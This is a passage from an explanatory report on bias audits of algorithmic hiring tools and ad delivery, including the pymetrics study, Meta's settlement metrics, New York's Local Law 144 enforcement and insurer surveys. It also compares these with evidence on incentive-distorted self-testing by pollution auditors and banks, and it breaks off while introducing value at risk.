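Researchers at pymetrics had also analyzed real applicants and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). But the company's researchers reported only aggregate results. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 through December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from a draft but not block the findings.

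They first pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which is above four-fifths. This agreed with the company's own analysis. New York lets employers pool data from several jobs and companies, so an audit using these records could have published the same figure.

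The researchers then analyzed each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had adverse impact against them.

Some of those 136 could be false alarms, because the researchers ran hundreds of tests. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants:

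| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

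Small samples are unlikely to explain the result for Black applicants. The data include slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, so chance should affect the Hispanic ratios at least as much. Yet only six positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants after the correction.

The last column is easy to misquote. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The percentages differ because someone who applies for three jobs, one of them with adverse impact, counts as an affected applicant even though only one of the three applications is affected. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants rather than of their applications.

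If the models for these positions had recommended each group at the same rate as the most recommended group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. The results were worse for some of the combined groups that the 2020 audit left out. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

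### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 (White) |
| Finance | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

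Each job has a ratio far below four-fifths, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The pooled ratio is exactly 1, even though Black applicants are at a disadvantage for the finance job.

In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, described a similar example as "roughly the pattern we found." But complete reversals must have been rare, because only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Much of the masking probably came from dilution. Suppose ten jobs each have their own model and attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants. Nine models recommend 60% of both groups, and the tenth recommends 60% of the White applicants but 30% of the Black ones. The tenth job's ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 57% ÷ 60% = 0.95.

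Pooling similar jobs doesn't solve the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the ratios within broad occupations, nearly all the averages for Black applicants were above 0.8, even where many individual positions had adverse impact:

| Occupation | Positions with enough data | Average ratio for Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
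| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and financial operations | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |

The exception was architecture and engineering, with an average of 0.65, but that covers only eight positions.

Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose a warehouse model recommends 70% of both Black and White applicants, and a finance model recommends 30% of both. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to the finance job and 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply to the warehouse job, the pooled rates are 38% and 62%, a ratio of 0.61. Comparing applicants only within each employer, as DCI Consulting Group does in its New York audits, reduces this problem.

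Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They argue that the federal guidelines were written to identify discrimination by a single employer, so a ratio pooled across many employers applies them incompletely at best. The drawback of testing each position is that samples are smaller. Even with four years of data, more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, and a yearly audit would have less. Pooling is easier to defend as a fallback for those positions. For the rest, an auditor could report how many positions it tested and how many had a ratio below 0.8, which would be more informative than a single average.

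### Why models that passed could still fall short

None of the three studies establishes why models that passed the company's test had low ratios in use. One likely reason is that real applicants differed from the bias group. Suppose a model passes 50% of Black players and 55% of White players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.91. If the people who apply to a bank play the games differently, the same model might pass 48% of the bank's Black applicants and 64% of its White applicants, a ratio of 0.75.

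Bana suspects that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. For instance, one game measures players' appetite for risk by having them pop balloons, and that appetite may depend on how much money they grew up with. She also points out that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. She offers these as guesses, because the study has no causal evidence.

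The company's yearly checks should have caught at least some of these models. Bommasani and colleagues don't report whether the checks did, or whether pymetrics replaced any of the models behind the 82 positions. A regulator would want to know whether a firm found and fixed a bad model within a year or never noticed it.

### How far the findings reach

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Some employers did not let pymetrics collect it, and some applicants may have declined to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people of unknown race or test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the totals, but the missing answers could make any single ratio too low or too high, as in the New York audits.

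The legal meaning of the results is also uncertain. The researchers applied a US standard to a worldwide set of applicants. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, and the country was missing for 54%. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether a model with a low ratio was good at picking workers. An employer could still argue business necessity, and the researchers could not say whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

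The researchers treated every score below 0.5 as a rejection, as pymetrics does in its own published results. Some employers sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead, and the study doesn't show whom they hired. It also covers only one vendor, whose games differ from the résumé screening that other companies sell.

The data end in December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so the study doesn't show whether the law changed anything. It does show that the pooled ratio, which the law still allows, can look fine while a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs with adverse impact.

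Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants past the screen, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would fill the gap in performance data by showing whether the people a model rejects would have done well. Employers would have to spend time interviewing people whom the model rates poorly, but a small sample might be enough for a job with thousands of applicants.

### People whom every model rejects

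Impact ratios describe groups, so they can't show whether the same person keeps getting rejected. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Employers that test their own models would not detect this pattern, because each sees only its own rejections.

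Applicants' rejections overlap across employers partly because the company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Some of the overlap could also be legitimate, since a weak candidate may deserve rejection from several jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not separate the two explanations.

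The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so no applicant was rejected repeatedly for having a weaker résumé. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that sharing a vendor causes repeated rejection.

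The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so no one in the sample would have been rejected by every employer. But people usually apply to only a few jobs, and the researchers estimate that an applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand. If the models' decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

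### Meta's tests under a government settlement

Meta, which owns Facebook, has had to test its own system against targets it agreed on with the government. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other traits. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the settlement required Meta to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and to develop a system to reduce disparities in who sees these ads. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023.

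For each housing ad, Meta compares the people who were eligible to see it with the people who did. The "variance" is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the variance is 8%. The targets set the minimum share of ads that must stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviews Meta's results, gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 views from May through August 2024:

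| Trait | Variance limit | Target share of ads | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta measures each ad separately and then counts how many pass. An ad shown mostly to men therefore can't cancel out one shown mostly to women, as it could in a pooled ratio.

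The limits are fairly loose, though. If women are half of the eligible audience and 40% of the actual one, the ad meets the 10% limit even though women saw it at only two-thirds the rate of men. The gap can be wider for small groups. If Black users are 10% of the eligible audience and 5% of the actual one, and everyone else counts as one group, the variance is only 5%, but Black users saw the ad at less than half the rate of other users.

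Meta can also satisfy the metrics by "leveling down", as the advocacy group Upturn points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025). Suppose the eligible audience is half women, and 600 men and 400 women see an ad. Meta could cut the variance from 10% to zero by showing the ad to 200 fewer men, without showing it to any more women.

The outside review was more demanding than a typical New York audit, but the reviewer still depended on Meta. Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. The department published the five reports that Guidehouse issued between June 2023 and October 2024. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold for assigning users to a race, as they were in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data. It accepted Meta's 50% threshold as consistent with common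 practice. It also calculated that undersized samples and omitted views could not account for the margin by which Meta beat its targets.

For the real ads, Guidehouse received only totals for each ad and no records of individual users. The shares it recalculated from those totals matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's final arithmetic, but Guidehouse could not check whether the totals were correct.

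## What auditors, firms and enforcement records report

Readers of a published hiring audit can't check the data behind its figures, just as Guidehouse couldn't check the data behind Meta's totals. Auditors know more about where the numbers come from. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York City's law between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. Most were auditors, lawyers or consultants who help companies prepare for an audit.

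The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits did not take part. An auditor who does inadequate work has little reason to accept an interview, and most who accepted sell services connected to the law. Their accounts can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

### How the data reach the auditor

The law puts its duties on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the data. One auditor said "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor" and described having to press vendors hard for records. Others said nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their clients had blocked access.

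Once the data arrive, someone has to choose which records to analyze. The same auditor said that the city's guidance barely mentions sampling, so "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men in both spring and fall, but 35% of women in spring and 45% in fall, with equal numbers of applicants in each season. The women's impact ratio for the full year is 0.80. An audit of the fall alone would report 0.90, and a reader would be unlikely to notice.

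Clients can also supply selective data without acting in bad faith. Another auditor said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. If clients supply more data only after a bad first result, only the ratios that are low by chance get rechecked. Published ratios would then be too high on average, even if every calculation was correct.

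The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that some auditors still guessed them from names. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. Calculating an impact ratio requires the sex split among both the applicants and the people selected. If the client assumed half for both, the ratio would be 1 regardless of what the tool did. Other clients claimed that their tools couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on ethnicity or sex.

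### Who counts as an independent auditor

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

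Two interviewees worried that the fee could compromise an auditor's independence. Another argued for closer ties with clients, because helping them manage their data had made a better audit possible. Both views are reasonable, since an auditor who works closely with a client may get better records but also has more to lose by reporting a bad result. Two interviewees who declined to call themselves auditors said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than helping with the audits.

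Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, on the grounds that the department was independent. The city's rule doesn't allow anyone who works for the employer during the audit to conduct it, so these audits would not comply.

Groves and colleagues recommend setting standards for auditors and creating an oversight body like the one that supervises US accounting firms. They also suggest that future laws place duties on vendors, which would address the problem of access to data. New York put the duty on employers mainly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

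Several auditors saw benefits. One said the audits had led clients to gather the information about an AI system in a single document. Another presented the law to clients as a "golden opportunity" to change how their organizations work. Consultants who sell that kind of change have an interest in promoting it, but better records would be useful even if the published ratio had no value.

### How the law's scope narrowed

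Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken its definition of a covered tool. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the final version of the city's rule, from January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use that condition to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it.

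This shows that industry asked for a narrow scope and got one, but not how much its lobbying affected the outcome. The agency couldn't have deleted the phrase, which was already in the 2021 statute, but it could have interpreted it more broadly. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the civil society side, and auditors would gain business from a wider definition.

Under the law's wording, whether an employer needs an audit depends on whether its tool substantially assists a decision. That depends on how recruiters use the tool, so two employers could buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Most employers that answered the survey in *Null Compliance* said that the law did not apply to them.

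### Employers that stopped using the tools

Some employers avoided the audit by giving up the software. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, said people had told him they were giving up AI they had used before (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, September 2024). Some of his clients feared that dropping the AI would make their applicant pools less diverse, especially in fields such as private equity, where firms often recruit by word of mouth.

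Nobody has counted these employers, and the account comes secondhand from a lawyer who advises them. Applicants lose out only if the software was fairer than the recruiters who replaced it, and the law doesn't require data on human decisions. Schulman's clients had also hoped that AI would help them find people they "might not otherwise have contacted." That sounds like software for finding candidates before they apply, which the law doesn't cover, so some employers may have given up tools that never needed an audit.

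To an outsider, an employer that drops a covered tool looks the same as one that still uses it and ignores the law.

### The case that firms and auditors make

Employers' reluctance is partly about cost. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. The study doesn't give prices, so it can't show whether audits are unreasonably expensive.

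One interviewee also noted that a low published ratio could support a lawsuit or regulatory action. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their current audits under legal privilege, which keeps the lawyers' advice confidential. A private review may help a company correct a mistake, but regulators and applicants may never learn the results.

One auditor was unsure whether the rules apply the daily fine per audit or per candidate, which could vastly change what a large employer owes. The same auditor said that the city's switch from average to median scores partway through had caused delays and extra work.

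Another complaint is that the city's formula compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which an auditor can identify only after seeing the results. One auditor said that traditional analyses choose the groups to compare in advance, and that the city's approach lets people pick data to make a tool look unbiased. The more predictable effect is that a fair tool looks worse. Suppose seven racial groups each have 100 applicants, and a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection. On average, the highest group selection rate will be about 57% and the lowest about 43%. The ratio between them is roughly 0.76, so an employer could publish a ratio below four-fifths for a fair tool.

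### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper.

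Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and produced many of those published in New York.

The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Both sets of reviewers looked at the same documents, though, so the gap between one and 17 is still striking. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They had taken the companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither set of reviewers could have found an employer that used a covered tool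 and had posted nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general help line, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

In 2024, DCWP told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints under the law. It later responded to the review by saying it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most calls are misrouted. Many applicants also don't know that software screened them, and those who do can't see how much weight a recruiter gave its score. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* called the burden of proof on a job seeker impossible.

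According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. The interviews and demonstrations could show how recruiters use a score, which determines whether the law applies.

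But DCWP, citing limited resources, declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Without a search for unreported violations, an employer that posts nothing still faces little risk unless someone complains.

### The agency under new leadership

DCWP has since become more aggressive in other areas. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (Gibson Dunn, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, 2026). In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and said it had sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses. Gibson Dunn reports that the department won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil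 penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against one agency accused of charging job seekers prohibited placement fees.

Those cases did not involve automated hiring tools. No penalty under Local Law 144 was known as of early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during the comptroller's review period as "rare", so DCWP may have sent warnings or taken other steps that it didn't publicize.

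The department now has more capacity to act. It has gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing in which the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for regulating AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

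### What insurers say about their own testing

Colorado has waived the part of its insurers' reports that would describe bias tests, so surveys are the best available evidence of how many insurers run them. Sixteen states, including Colorado, surveyed 93 large health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) published the results in May 2025. Eighty-four companies answered these questions about their AI and machine learning models:

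| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you test for bias in modeling data? | 59 (70%) | 25 |
| Do you test for bias in algorithmic outcomes? | 63 (75%) | 21 |
| Do you use statistical methods to infer protected traits? | 32 (38%) | 52 |
| Do you audit your models? | 59 (70%) | 25 |

A "yes" could mean anything from one check of one model to a yearly test of all of them. The survey asked companies to describe their methods, and some gave details. One insurer compares its model's predictions with what later happened to patients, and checks whether the errors are similar across age, race and sex. Another wrote only that it uses an "industry standard approach". A third answered the question about bias in outcomes by describing human oversight and links to source documents, neither of which measures a difference between groups. The published descriptions aren't matched to the yes-or-no answers,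 so readers can't tell how many of the 63 companies run a real comparison.

At least 31 companies said they test outcomes for bias but do not infer any protected trait. They may have race data that members reported themselves, or they may test only for differences by age or sex. Kallus and colleagues noted in 2019 that health plans lacked race data for most members, so some of these tests probably leave out race or many members.

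Tests that rely on inferred race can also be flawed. One insurer uses BIFSG for members whose race it can't establish from other records, and keeps only inferences with a probability of at least 90%. In the tax study by Elzayn and colleagues, that threshold would have identified at most about 36% of Black taxpayers. The insurer's members may differ from those taxpayers, but it could still miss many of the people it most needs to count.

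The states promised to keep each company's answers confidential and not to use them to judge compliance, which gave insurers less reason to exaggerate. But the companies were still answering their own regulators, so they had some reason to appear careful. The "no" answers are therefore more credible than the "yes" answers. Twenty-one insurers said they did not test outcomes for bias, although a few may have had nothing to test, since at least six of the 84 insurers did not yet use AI.

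The survey came before Colorado extended its governance rule to health plans in October 2025. If the states repeated the question after a testing rule took effect, they could see whether more companies claimed to test, but they would need the test results to know whether outcomes had become fairer.

There is no comparable figure for life insurers, the companies that Colorado's draft test covered. Fourteen states selected 179 of them for a survey in May 2023, but it asked about governance. In NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 53 companies said they had adopted practices to ensure they had the resources and knowledge to comply with the law, including unfair discrimination law, in pricing and underwriting, and 42 said they had not. A company that had hired a compliance officer could answer yes without ever comparing outcomes by race. Humphreys (2025),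 in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, confirms that the earlier surveys of car, home and life insurers did not focus on testing.

The NAIC's pilot of a tool for evaluating insurers' AI could produce better evidence if examiners use it to inspect the tests themselves. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part in 2026, despite heavy criticism from industry trade groups.

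## How incentives distort test results: evidence from pollution audits and bank risk models

Few hiring audits are checked by an independent second measurement, so it is hard to know how often a firm's interest in passing has changed the result. Firms in pollution control and banking have a longer record of running their own tests. In both fields, researchers have compared the reported numbers with evidence the firm could not choose, such as a surprise reading at a factory or a borrower's default.

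### Choosing among defensible analyses

Suppose a hiring tool ought to fail a bias test, but each reasonable way of running the test has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. A firm that runs one analysis has a 20% chance of a pass. If it runs ten and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

The firm can then report only the analysis that passed, and every figure in the report will be correct. Ten analyses are easy to find, because two options each for the time period, the way of pooling jobs, the comparison group and the threshold for assigning race give 16 combinations. This can happen without dishonesty, since an analyst who gets a bad result may look harder for mistakes than one who gets a good result.

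The 89% figure is too high for most real cases, because analyses of the same applicants tend to agree. If the ten analyses formed two sets of five, and those within each set always gave the same answer, the firm would have only two chances to pass, and the figure would be 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 20%.

Fixing the analysis before anyone sees the data stops the firm from choosing among the ten results and brings the chance back to 20%, however much those results would have differed. But a firm that has tested similar models before may know which method is lenient and commit to that one. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the method itself or by requiring the results of all ten. Colorado's life insurers wanted to choose their own method of inferring race.

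### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000.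 The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
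- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise readings at some plants under the usual system. For particles in smoke, auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

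| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Plants under both systems had the same advance notice of the auditor's visit. Some may have run more cleanly that day, but that can't explain the difference between the two systems.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the usual one. The improvement therefore came largely from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

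Plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

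The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or disconnected utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was below 1.5 times the limit. More accurate audits changed behavior mainly where a bad result had serious consequences. New York's hiring law attaches no consequences to a bad ratio, so better audits alone might change little there.

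### What the trial could not separate

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. So the trial can't show how much of the 80% came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat checks.

The evidence for the effect of the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. But auditors had already reported higher pollution at these plants in the first year, so the bonus can't explain the reform's whole effect. Something else that changed in the second year could also have caused the rise.

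Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform reinforce one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still write favorable reports. Checks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. This argument is plausible, and if it is right, a city that only moved audit fees into a central fund could not count on an improvement close to 80%.

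The reforms also didn't get more plants to file audits. About 30% of plants in the reformed system filed none in each year, some because they had closed or were exempt, and the rate was similar under the usual system. Randomly assigning auditors in New York would likewise do nothing about employers that decide the law does not apply to them.

The researchers estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call these numbers "far from definitive." They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that auditors and checkers could start to collude over a longer period. Pollution audits are also easier to repeat than hiring audits, because a second team can measure at the same pipe a few days later without needing applicants' records or access to a hiring tool.

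### German banks' estimates of default risk

Bank regulators rely on the firm's own model rather than on an outside auditor. They require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. For the unsecured part of a loan, the standard calculation is:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × loan amount

Basel I, the international rules from 1988, gave ordinary company loans a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 required €8 of capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate gave a lower risk weight. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

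Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default. Banks moved their loans in stages to a new system in which these estimates determined required capital, so a company might borrow from one bank that had already moved its loan and another that had not. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower.

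At the median estimate of 0.38%, a bank needed €5.19 of capital for a €100 unsecured loan. If that estimate was 22% to 29% too low, the bank should have held between €5.85 and €6.09.

The researchers could also see which borrowers defaulted from 2008 to 2012. The averages below come from the 45 banks that adopted the new system, out of 1,603 in the data:

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not determine capital |
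|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest rates on them, which suggests that the banks knew about risks their reported estimates left out. The evidence on interest rates is less direct, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

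Banks' estimates of the probability of default were furthest off where a low estimate reduced required capital the most. Required capital rises most steeply with the estimated probability when that probability is small. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of that came from the loans rated safest.

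Banks did not move their loans in random order, but supervisors approved the best-performing models first, which should have made those estimates more accurate. The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the order. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalized banks using the new system.

Part of the gap could arise without deliberate manipulation. If several banks assess a borrower, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan, so a bank tends to make loans whose risk its model underestimates. Two findings fit this explanation: the underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before it, and banks didn't systematically lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of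 fraud. Whatever the cause, approving a model in advance did not keep it accurate once the bank had a reason to prefer low estimates.

### Banks that rate the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States. Large companies often take out a single loan from a group of banks, and regulators collect each bank's risk estimates for loans of $20 million or more. The researchers compared each of 15 banks' estimates with the median for the same loan in the same quarter, from 2010 to 2013.

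One bank's estimated probabilities of default were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risks tended to report lower probabilities. Across whole loan portfolios, the probabilities reported by banks with low and high capital differed by up to one percentage point, which could raise a typical portfolio's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

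The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect some banks being more comfortable with risk. The link was also stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. The low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of the reported estimates.

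This study did not check the banks' estimates against actual defaults, so it measures how much the banks disagree, not how accurate they are. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital. Other regulators could still use the method. An insurance regulator, for example, could have several companies' models score the same applicants and look for models whose results consistently favor the company that uses them. Plosser and Santos warn that such comparisons can backfire if firms learn to report what they expect the others to report.

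### Trading losses that exceeded the reported risk

Banks also model how much they could lose by trading stocks, bonds and currencies. The usual measure is "value at risk", the amount that a bank's daily loss should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, so even a reckless bank that reports honestly should have a breach on about one day in 100.

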